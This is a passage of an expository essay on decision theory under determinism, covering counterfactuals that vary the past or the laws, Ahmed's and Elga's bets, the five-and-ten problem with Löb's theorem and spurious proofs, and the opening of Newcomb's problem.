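The objective view should be strongest if the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the exact state of the world at any one time entail its state at every other time. Much of the trouble over untossed coins and untreated patients came from chance, which a deterministic world doesn't have. But in such a world people's actions are also determined, which makes it hard to say what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

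### The past or the laws

Suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic and that you kept your hand down at noon. The actual past and the actual laws together entail that your hand stayed down, so they could not both have been the same if you had raised it. Either something would have broken the laws, or the past would have been different at every earlier time, because two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are exactly alike either at all times or at none. Both options seem wrong, since nobody breaks a law of physics by raising a hand, and nothing you do at noon affects the distant past.

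Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that the past and the laws are outside your control, but together they entail what you do, which seems to be within your control. So you can't hold fixed everything outside your control and still vary the act.

Lewis gave up the laws. On his account, the closest world where you raise your hand has exactly our history until shortly before noon. Then a small miracle happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. The miracle breaks our laws but not the slightly different laws of the world where it happens.

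Cian Dorr pointed out that this has strange consequences, using an example that McNamara repeats in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is true. During one debate, nobody puts a glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's account, if somebody had, there would have been a miracle, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

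In Dorr's closest worlds, by contrast, our laws hold without exception, and history differs from ours in microscopic detail all the way back but looks much the same on a large scale. On this view, the glass of water doesn't threaten Frank's career. But if you had raised your hand at noon, the state of the universe billions of years ago would have been very slightly different, even though you have no causal influence on it.

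### Two bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this puzzle into a series of bets. The simplest version comes from Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there never has been and never will be a miracle. You have to take one of two bets:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

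Since you are certain there is no miracle, you are certain that a pays $10 and b pays $1. It seems obvious that you should take a.

A causal decision theorist who uses Lewis's counterfactuals has to disagree. Suppose you are in fact going to take a. Then a would pay $10, but taking b would have required a miracle, so b would have paid $11. Now suppose you are in fact going to take b. Then b would pay $1, while a would have required a miracle and paid nothing. If p is your credence that you will take a, the counterfactual expectations are

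U(a) = p · 10 + (1 − p) · 0 = 10p,

U(b) = p · 11 + (1 − p) · 1 = 10p + 1.

Bet b comes out a dollar ahead whatever p is, so CDT recommends it even though you are certain it will leave you $9 worse off.

These counterfactuals satisfy the matching condition, since each bet, if taken, pays what the agent believed it would pay. The bad advice comes entirely from beliefs about the bet not taken, which the matching condition doesn't constrain. Experience won't correct these beliefs either. An agent who takes bet a wins $10 and believes that bet b would have paid $11, and an agent who takes bet b wins $1 and believes that bet a would have paid nothing.

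In Ahmed's own version, you are very confident, but not certain, that some deterministic theory is true, and you win a dollar by betting correctly on whether it is. McNamara finds that CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals always permits you to bet against the theory, and requires you to if you give any credence to the theory's being false whatever you do. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) say in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that under CDT you should deny Newtonian physics no matter how confident you are that it is true.

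With Dorr's counterfactuals, CDT recommends a, because the laws would have held whichever bet you took. But Gallow offers a similar bet against Dorr's account. The payoffs are the same, but "the initial conditions of the universe were c" replaces "no miracle", and you are certain that they were c. On Dorr's account, the initial conditions would have been different if you had taken the other bet, so the calculation is the same as before and CDT again values b a dollar more than a.

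Dorr replies that such situations are so outlandish that we shouldn't trust our judgments about them. This is fairly persuasive for the companion bet, since nobody knows the exact initial conditions of the universe. It would be much less persuasive for the bet on the laws, because people endorse and deny physical theories all the time.

### Elga's challenge

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no third kind of counterfactual can give both of two answers that causal decision theorists want. The proof covers any rule for supposing that an agent performs an act, provided the rule turns the agent's credences into new coherent credences on which the act is certain. Conditional probability is one such rule, and Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals supply another.

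In both of Elga's problems, you either raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose you think D more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now.

In the law bet, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. It seems you should raise your hand. In the second problem, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", you gain $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and another $1,000 if you keep your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the predictor's forecast. Causal decision theorists say you should take the extra $1,000, because the million depends on something you can't affect.

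Write P₁ for your credences on the supposition that you raise your hand and P₂ for your credences on the supposition that you keep it down. Raising your hand is the better choice in the law bet only if

P₁(D) > P₂(not-D).

In Newcomb on the past, keeping your hand down is supposed to be right however large the prizes are. If raising your hand made H more probable by even a tiny amount, a large enough prize for H would outweigh the $1,000. So we need

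P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H).

Logic supplies the rest. If D is true and you raise your hand, then H is true, because the state of the world in 1900 and D together entailed whatever you did. So P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H). If H is true and you keep your hand down, then D is false, so P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not-D). Putting these together gives

P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not-D),

which contradicts what the law bet requires.

A similar argument restates the original puzzle in terms of credences. Suppose your credences in D and H stay the same whether you suppose that you raise your hand or that you keep it down. If you raise it, D entails H, so P(D) can be no greater than P(H). If you keep it down, D entails not-H, so P(D) can be no greater than P(not-H). Since P(H) and P(not-H) add up to 1, P(D) can be at most one half. Anyone who thinks D more likely than not therefore can't hold both the past and the laws fixed.

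Each familiar theory gets one of the two problems "wrong". Lewis's counterfactuals fail in the law bet. If you decide by Dorr's counterfactuals, or by EDT's conditional probabilities, you give up the $1,000 in Newcomb on the past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz finds this hard to justify even if the past does depend counterfactually on the act. Raising your hand would not make H true, so it would bring about nothing good and would cost you $1,000.

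One of Ahmed's bets has the same structure as Newcomb on the past. Ahmed thinks it obvious that you should act as the desirable past would have determined you to act. Schwarz has the opposite intuition, and thinks that Ahmed wins readers over by describing the bet loosely. Suppose the bet is that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine you to lower your hand. In a deterministic world, this amounts to a bet that you will lower your hand, and you can make sure of winning it. This is also true if a bookmaker settles the bet by watching your hand. But if the bet is on a detailed description of the world thousands of years ago, Schwarz thinks it really is Newcomb's problem. That leaves the law bet as the serious difficulty for CDT, and Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about that bet.

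### Keeping the world in charge

Gallow tries to keep both the past and the laws by giving up a rule of inference that standard theories accept. Under that rule, if the laws would have held and the past would have been the same, then whatever they jointly entail would also have been true. On Gallow's theory, causal counterfactuals presuppose a system of causal influence, and only what lies causally downstream of the act may vary. Neither the laws nor the initial conditions are downstream of your choice, so each would have been the same if you had chosen differently. CDT then recommends bet a both times.

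Here the world's causal structure determines the right counterfactuals, which is what an objectivist wants. But there is no possible world in which you choose differently while the past and the laws both stay the same, so Gallow's counterfactuals don't describe any one way that things could have gone. The credences they support also don't fit together into the single coherent set that Elga's proof assumes, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A bet that depends on the past and the laws together would need separate treatment, because what would have been true of each doesn't determine what would have been true of both.

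Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Their example is Simone, who is sure that the laws are deterministic and 99% confident of some proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false she loses $10. She also knows that, if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at

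0.99 · 10,000 − 0.01 · 10 = $9,899.90,

although she can't win without a breach of the laws. Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if I were to bet, I would win a car" is very probably true. But they call it irrelevant to her choice, because she is certain that winning would violate the actual laws. They drop that outcome and rescale her remaining credences, so the bet is worth −$10 and she should decline. On this view the world determines which counterfactuals are true, and what the deliberator knows determines which of them count.

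This doesn't help with the law bet. Williamson and Sandgren blame that problem on the standard semantics of counterfactuals, and Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes two remedies they propose. One lets the closest world be an impossible one, where you act differently even though the past and the laws are the same. The other denies that the law bet is a genuine decision.

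Kment also gives a case in which ignoring unlawful outcomes isn't enough, even for a bet on the past. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. You win $1 if you raise your hand and either the coin landed heads or the past determines that you keep your hand down. You also win $1 if you keep your hand down, the coin landed tails, and the past determines that you keep it down. In a deterministic world, you can win by raising your hand only if the coin landed heads, so raising it wins 40% of the time and keeping it down wins 60% of the time. But each act could lawfully win or lose, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing. It then recommends raising your hand, as ordinary CDT does.

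Kment's own theory starts from the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, which include the laws and usually the whole past. An act's value is that of the outcome it would have, given all those facts. If they rule the act out, its value is undefined, so you should estimate each act's value on the assumption that the facts leave that act open. This gives the same advice as EDT if you are certain that the facts determine what you do, and the same advice as CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, the result is a weighted average.

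The theory can tell you to bet against a law that you think is probably true. Suppose you have the following credences:

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and determines that you deny it | 60% |
| L is true and determines that you assert it | 10% |
| L is false and nothing determines what you do | 30% |

You are 70% confident of L. But you can assert L only in the last two cases, where its probability is 10/40, or one quarter. You can deny L only in the first and last cases, where the probability that it is false is 30/90, or one third. So under Kment's rule you should deny L, which Kment finds plausible on reflection.

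The advice can also change abruptly. Suppose that in a Newcomb problem you are 99% sure the predictor is right and have a credence of one half that the million dollars is there. As long as you are certain that the past doesn't quite determine your choice, even if it makes one option 99.99% likely, leaving the extra $1,000 is worth $500,000 and taking it is worth $501,000. Once you are certain that it does, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment argues that this jump is reasonable because the relevant credences, which are conditional on each act's being possible, also jump.

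Kment's theory is objective about the value of an act, but in a deterministic world it gives that value only to the act the agent actually performs. The agent can compare acts only because she is uncertain which one she will perform. This is a large concession for an objectivist, because the objective view was supposed to supply facts about untaken actions.

### Letting the problem choose

McNamara thinks that causal decision theorists have paid too little attention to context. Which counterfactuals are true can depend on the conversation, as with Caesar in Korea, and McNamara proposes that it can also depend on the decision problem. Each problem raises a question, roughly "which background facts will combine with my act to produce an outcome?" The answer must be the same in the closest worlds as in the actual world, provided that it is causally independent of the act.

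In the law bet, the question is whether L is true. The closest worlds keep L's actual truth value, so each bet is worth your credence that it wins, and you should bet on L. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the question is how much money is in the box, so CDT recommends taking the extra $1,000 as usual.

The past bet is more complicated. McNamara uses these payoffs, where L and H together determine that you take bet c, and L and not-H together determine that you take bet d:

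| | H | not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Bet c | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet d | $10 | −$1 |

If the question is whether H is true, d is better by $9 in both columns. But you are nearly certain of L, and if L is true, c guarantees a gain of $1 and d guarantees a loss of $1. You could equally well draw the table with a column for L, and then c looks better. McNamara concludes that the problem raises two competing questions. Keeping the answers to both would make one of the bets impossible, so the theory keeps only what the two have in common, which here is nothing. Many orderings of worlds then become admissible, and on the model McNamara uses, your credence in each counterfactual equals the ordinary conditional probability. Bet c is worth about $1 and bet d about −$1, the same values as in EDT.

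Elga's proof doesn't apply to this theory, because it assumes that an agent supposes an act in the same way in both problems, whereas McNamara's counterfactuals now depend partly on the prizes. Someone with the same beliefs and the same two acts holds L fixed when the payoffs depend on L, but not when they depend on H. The world still limits what can be held fixed, since facts that depend causally on the act can't serve as answers, but context decides a great deal. It is also unclear why the past bet raises two questions and Newcomb's problem only one, since one could also ask in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor is accurate. McNamara replies that holding this answer fixed would plausibly let the past vary with the choice, and that the predictor's accuracy may not be causally independent of the choice anyway.

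### Changing one's mind while deliberating

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, seeks a solution by questioning Elga's use of the same credences in both problems. Fusco argues that learning about the prizes can change how likely you think you are to perform each act, which in turn changes your other credences.

In one of Fusco's examples, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go there. If you are 75% confident you will stay, staying is worth 0.75 · 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 · 15 = $3.75. But if you set out for Secaucus, you become more confident that she predicted it, and once you are more than 40% confident that you are going, going looks better. Fusco's theory permits any choice that still looks best once you are nearly certain you will make it, so you may stay or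 go.

Fusco applies this to Elga's problems. In the law bet, you can become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In Newcomb on the past, you can become confident that you will keep your hand down. By the time you act, you have different credences in the two problems, so no single set of credences needs to support both answers. Fusco claims this works without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different.

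This does not seem to be enough. Elga's chain of inequalities holds for any credences, including those you have after deliberating about the law bet. Fusco's own rule is that supposing an act doesn't change your credence in anything you are certain is causally independent of it, and H is about the past. So P₁(H) = P₂(H), and the chain again gives P₁(D) ≤ P₂(not-D). However confident you are that you will raise your hand, denying D still comes out at least as good as endorsing it. Endorsing D can come out better only if H is less probable on the supposition that you keep your hand down than on the supposition that you raise it, which would let the past vary with what you do. The Hoboken example avoids this because its predictor could have been wrong, whereas D can't be wrong about what you do if it is true.

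Others conclude that the bets are not proper tests of a decision theory. James Joyce argues that if D is true, only one act is open to you and you aren't really choosing, so you should evaluate your options on the assumption that D is false. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. If determinism is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If determinism is false, betting on it pays nothing and betting against it pays $1. Joyce's reasoning apparently implies that someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it, risking a million dollars to win one. Schwarz tentatively suggests that in both the law bet and the past bet there is no fact about what you should do, because supposing the acts is undefined.

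### One set of counterfactuals?

Lewis and Dorr each offer a single set of counterfactuals, and given either account of closeness, the facts and the laws determine which counterfactuals are true. But the facts and the laws don't determine which account an agent should use to make decisions. An objectivist who insists on one set, and wants it to describe genuinely possible worlds, has to accept either the odd advice about the law bet or the loss of $1,000 in Newcomb on the past. Elga's proof also applies to conditional probabilities, which depend only on the agent's credences, so a subjectivist who uses the same method of supposing acts in every problem faces the same choice.

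## Choosing between five and ten dollars

You can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both, and you care only about how much money you end up with. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this "five-and-ten problem" to show how hard it is to reason about one's own actions. The problem involves no chance, no predictor and no bet on the laws of nature, and the right answer is clearly the $10 bill. It should be an easy case for the subjective view, since you seem to need only a model of what you would get from each bill.

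### Counterfactuals as outputs of a model

A predictive model takes an input and returns an output. The model for the two bills is that whoever takes a bill gets its face value, so it returns 5 for the input "five" and 10 for "ten". The calculation is the same whether or not the input ever occurs. Similarly, a customer who only ever buys apples can still look up the price of pears on a price list. On this view, "if I took the ten, I would get ten" is just what the model returns and doesn't need a special fact about an action nobody performs. Anyone who can make predictions therefore needs almost nothing more to evaluate counterfactuals.

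*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) formalizes this idea. It describes an agent who predicts using weighted hypotheses. A hypothesis is any set of complete histories of the world, so it can be as specific as a single history or as general as "fire burns whatever people put in it". The agent discards the hypotheses that her observations refute. To answer a question about a history that did not happen, she uses the hypotheses that are compatible with what did happen and, separately, with the supposed history.

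If she asks what would have happened had she held her hand in a fire, practically all these hypotheses imply the same answer. If she asks whether rescuing Lehman Brothers would have averted the 2008 financial crisis, some imply that it would have and others that it wouldn't. If she asks what would have happened without gravity, she has no basis for an answer, because she has no tested hypothesis that applies.

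Their main result is that a logically omniscient agent gains nothing by adding counterfactuals to her data. Suppose she is certain what a counterfactual history would have led to and records this as if she had observed it. Her predictions about the actual world stay the same. She could be certain only because every relevant hypothesis with any weight already agreed on the outcome, so adding it to her data doesn't rule out any of them.

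The result fits the subjective view because it means the agent derives a counterfactual from her model, rather than needing it as further information about the world. But the result applies only to a reasoner who has thought of every hypothesis in advance, whereas Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that ordinary people use counterfactuals to test and repair their models. It also covers only predictions made after one of the histories has happened. Before she acts, the agent still has to predict what each option would lead to.

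A second result is less favorable to subjectivists. In this framework, a Bayesian agent puts all her weight on single complete histories. Once she takes the five, she has refuted every history in which she takes the ten, so she has no beliefs about what the ten would have brought. Her choice does not refute the general rule about face value, because that rule is compatible with taking either bill. So if counterfactuals belong to an agent's model, the model has to contain more than a probability for each complete history.

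### Two ways to set up the choice

Leonard Savage's 1954 framework leaves the agent's own choice out of the model. It starts with a set of states, which describe how things outside the agent's control might be, and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The definition of an act therefore includes what it would bring about in each state, so the agent never has to work this out.

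In return, she has to rank every function from states to consequences, including ones she thinks absurd. One such "act" wins her the lottery if it rains and starts a nuclear war if it doesn't. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts to rank. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it determines a unique set of probabilities for the states. The acts have no probabilities, so the framework can't represent her opinions about what she will do.

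Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. It assigns both a probability and a desirability to each proposition in a single collection, which can include "I take the ten". The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If you are 90% sure that you will take the ten and otherwise expect to take the five, "I take one of the bills" is worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 5 = $9.50. The framework works with either EDT or CDT, though CDT needs an extra rule for supposing an act.

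Jeffrey and Bolker's framework covers only what the agent thinks possible. Bolker considered it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur. This is sensible for wars that depend on the rain, but much less so for the ten-dollar bill. An agent can be certain she won't take the ten without thinking she is unable to. The framework treats that certainty as impossibility, so it leaves "I take the ten" out of her preferences. Savage's framework avoids the problem only because it leaves out her beliefs about her own choice, which doesn't help an agent who can study herself and predict what she will do.

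### When the agent knows what it will do

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the five. Its probability of getting ten dollars, given that it takes the ten, is

P(gets 10 | takes ten) = P(gets 10 and takes ten) / P(takes ten) = 0/0.

If an agent is certain that it will take the five, the conditional expectation for taking the ten is undefined, so EDT can't compare the bills. Such certainty is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian models, which assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If the agent is a program that knows its own code and its inputs, those consequences include its next action.

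Demski and Garrabrant explain why it often doesn't help for an agent to be uncertain about its own action because its hardware might fail. Imagine a robot that almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would probably do other terrible things. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left. This conditional expectation is well defined and may even be accurate, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a healthy robot went right. Similarly, an agent might believe that it would take the ten only during a malfunction in which it also tore up the money. It would then value the ten at nothing and take the five.

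Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that works like a betting market. A rich trader bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the ten. The agent follows the market's prices and takes the five, which cancels the bet. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round, so the agent may keep taking the five forever.

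### How a proof can cost an agent five dollars

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong in a stranger way. The explanation uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can prove statements about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

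The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". It assumes that the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P. If L has a proof, the system can prove L and, by checking that proof, can also prove that L has one. From these two results it can prove P, which by assumption guarantees P. So if L has a proof, then P. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L therefore has a proof, and P follows. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves P.

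In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent and its surroundings are both computer programs, and the agent knows the code of both. The surroundings pay the face value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The design looks safe because the agent takes the smaller bill only if it has proved that doing so is better.

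The trouble comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". The statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". The agent's formal system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find.
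2. Then the agent will take the five, because S makes the five look better.
3. It will get 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It will not take the ten, so the second half of S is also true, because its condition is false.
5. So if S has such a proof, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. More time to think makes this worse, since an agent that gives up early doesn't find the proof, so it takes the ten.

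Because the agent's search is limited, step 6 strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) follows work by Critch in giving a version that applies once the limit is large enough. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof has a good result there, because two copies of a program that searches for a proof of the other's cooperation both find one and cooperate.

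Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S "spurious", and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same problem in settings without proofs. The agent has made no logical error, and S is true. But "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, which also makes "if I take the ten, I get a million" true. The matching condition doesn't exclude S because it tests only S's claim about the bill the agent takes, and that claim is true.

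We could require that an agent not expect two different payoffs from the same action. This would at least expose a conflict, because the agent can also prove "if I take the ten, I get 10" directly from the code of its surroundings. But the requirement doesn't determine which of the two statements the agent should give up, and logically both are true.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the error to the agent's rule, which amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the five, I will take the five". The agent wrongly treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it, and by Löb's theorem, any rule of this form yields a proof that the agent will take the five.

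The example has a built-in bias, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about the payoffs of both bills, shortest first, and takes the bill that is better according to the first proof it finds. In surroundings this simple, it takes the ten because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the surroundings in a form that is hard to analyse, the proof of the true payoffs becomes long while the spurious proof hardly grows, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

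In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when this happens for one class of agents. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without updating on what it observes.) These agents can tell immediately whether any given statement has a proof. For each bill, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that, ties aside, the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the five. The choice therefore depends on an arbitrary detail of the search, and an agent that first tries $0 for the ten and $5 for the five will take the five.

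### Remedies

A price list gives sensible answers about pears partly because nobody uses it to deduce what the customer will buy. The proof-seeking agent uses the same knowledge to work out both how much it would get by taking each bill and which bill it will take, and the second conclusion makes the first unreliable. The remedies try to keep the two deductions separate.

One approach, which Vladimir Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe, is to make the agent take any action it can prove it won't take. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) develops this idea, which he shares with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks each action for such a proof, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

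If the formal system proves only truths, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the ten. This also rules out a spurious proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0". The agent can prove from the code of its surroundings that the ten pays 10, and combining that with the spurious proof would prove that it won't take the ten, which the system can't prove. So the agent finds only the correct payoff for each bill, and takes the ten.

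Benson-Tilsen shows that something like playing chicken is unavoidable for the agents described above. The only search order that guarantees the best available payoff starts, for each action, with the highest payoff anyone could get, and this has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Nor does the rule explain what makes the correct counterfactuals correct. It only keeps the agent from reaching the "silly" ones, and Slepnev admits that nobody can say exactly how these differ from "serious" ones.

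*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about modified copies of itself. One copy always takes the five, another always takes the ten, and the agent tries to prove what each would get. Since the second copy really does take the ten in its version of the problem, "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is false there. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly constructs counterfactual agents, so that an action doesn't look wise merely because a wise agent took it.

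This is close to what people do when they think about the problem from outside, and like Savage's approach, it treats the choice as a free input. But the agent has to know which part of the world to replace with the copy, which is easy with two bills on a table but hard if the world also contains other copies of the agent or programs that predict it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can imagine putting a different agent into the problem has already done "most of the work" by dividing the world into an agent and everything else.

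An agent that learns from experience can explore by taking each action at random with some small probability. It would then sometimes take the ten and get $10, and the trader who bet otherwise would lose money. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about other occasions.

However, exploring can be dangerous, because some actions are disastrous even once. It can also mislead the agent, because a random act may have different results from the same act done deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An agent that steals only on rare random occasions might still get the job and learn that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that steals on purpose.

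The last remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio and treat it as basic, so that an agent can have one even for an action it is certain not to take. By itself this only allows the agent to have an answer. It could still be certain that the ten would pay nothing. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* adds a constraint. Suppose the agent takes the ten with some small probability e. Then

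P(gets 10 | takes ten) = e/e = 1,

however small e is. If the agent uses the limit of this value as e shrinks to zero, the answer is still 1, and EDT takes the ten. The idea resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires strategies to remain sensible when every player might make a slip.

A later comment on the proposal points out that even an agent whose beliefs are limits of reasonable-looking ones can have perverse beliefs about an action it never takes. Suppose an agent chooses among three options in two stages. The first stage either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The second stage can settle on 1/2 because it believes that if it chose 1, the first stage would take the 0. The first stage never takes the 0, but some patterns of ever smaller slips link the two choices, and the link remains in the limit.

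People rarely have this trouble with money on a table. Someone who knows that they will take the ten may think "if I took the five, I'd have to be blind". Demski and Garrabrant observe that this odd belief does no harm, because the person still expects to do worse with the five. A strange belief about the ten would do much more harm. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something that lets them take the ten, and nobody has fully explained what it is.

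### Is the justification circular?

Chris Leong, a writer on decision theory, raises a more general problem for anyone who says that counterfactuals are just part of a useful model. They have to explain why you shouldn't believe that the world would explode if you took the ten. Presumably they would say that agents with beliefs like that would do badly. But this is itself a counterfactual claim, since it compares what would happen if agents used different sets of counterfactuals. To make the comparison, you have to start from some view of what is possible, and you will tend to end up favoring that same view.

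Leong concludes that we can understand counterfactuals only from a perspective that already uses them. Leong accepts this circularity, arguing that the alternative is to reach a point where we can give no justification at all. Kant similarly held that the mind imposes basic frames, such as space and time, on experience, but Leong thinks such frames can be revised, as relativity revised Kant's. Critics replied that everyone rejects most circular arguments, so it isn't enough to say that some can be acceptable.

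The pseudonymous tailcalled (2022) won Leong's $1,000 prize for the best response with *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*. Tailcalled argues that people made up counterfactuals but causality is real. The universe looks as though it started in a highly ordered state and developed forwards under causal laws, and tailcalled argues that its history would be very hard to explain otherwise. On this view, counterfactuals are a convenient way to ask questions about this causal process.

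The essay first tries to justify causal reasoning from the viewpoint of someone about to deploy an AI system. Take two programs that differ only in that the second follows CDT in more of its decisions. If a program affects the world only through its outputs, has unlimited computing power, and exists to bring about certain consequences, then the second program will do better on average. tailcalled acknowledges that none of these assumptions is realistic. The argument is also circular, because the designer is already comparing what would happen with each program. Martín Soto makes essentially this objection in a comment on the essay.

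The essay's appeal to evolution is more promising. Organisms with slightly different genes reason in different ways, and those that reason causally leave more descendants, so their way of reasoning becomes common. This describes what happened without anyone having to judge what would have happened otherwise. But tailcalled concedes that some of the circularity may return when we say that these organisms spread because they reasoned causally.

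Evolution has variation, which a single agent making a single choice lacks. If a thousand people have each taken either a five or a ten, we can compare what the two groups received without using any counterfactuals. To conclude what you would get by taking the ten, we have to assume that you are like the others in the relevant ways. That assumption needs support too, but every prediction from past cases to new ones relies on a similar assumption, so the remaining circularity isn't specific to counterfactuals.

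*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* illustrates how the world can constrain a model's counterfactuals. A 1,000-ohm resistor has one volt across it and one milliamp flowing through it. If the power supply keeps the voltage constant, replacing the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one would halve the current. If it keeps the current constant, the same change would double the voltage. The present readings are the same in both cases, but an engineer can swap the resistor to find out which model is right.

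A commenter objected that this grounds counterfactuals in more counterfactuals, unless the engineer actually makes the swap. The essay's author agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to the map (the model) rather than the territory. But a map has to match the territory to be useful, and the author thinks this limits counterfactuals about as much as it limits probabilities.

That reply works if somebody tries the alternatives. A person who believes that the ten would explode can watch other people take tens and will soon learn that it wouldn't. Leong's circle does little harm here, because evidence can get in from outside. But it does harm the agent that relies on the distorted betting market. That agent's low opinion of the ten stops it from ever taking the ten, and it has no other agents to learn from. Its beliefs can be coherent and satisfy the matching condition in every round,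 and it will still end each round with $5 less than it could have had.

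## Newcomb's problem as seen by the agent, the predictor and an onlooker

A person with a wrong belief about ten-dollar bills can correct it by watching what other people get, but in Newcomb's problem people can know exactly what everyone else got and still disagree about what to do.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. If it predicted you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. You know all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and 99% of the time about people who take both.

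Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* gives Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from magazine readers who tried to solve the problem. Eighty-nine would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the situation was impossible.

### One set of payoffs, two sets of weights

There are four possible payoffs:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
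| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weights each payoff by the probability of those contents given the act. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works out the results:

V(one box) = 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = $990,000,

V(both boxes) = 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = $11,000.

CDT uses the probability of the contents alone, because your choice today has no effect on what the predictor did yesterday. If f is your credence that the opaque box is full, then

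U(one box) = 1,000,000f,

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000f + 1,000(1 − f) = 1,000,000f + 1,000.

CDT therefore values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, whatever f is. CDT and EDT average the same payoffs and differ only in the weights. EDT uses P(contents | act), which changes from one row of the table to the other, while CDT uses P(contents), which is the same in both rows.

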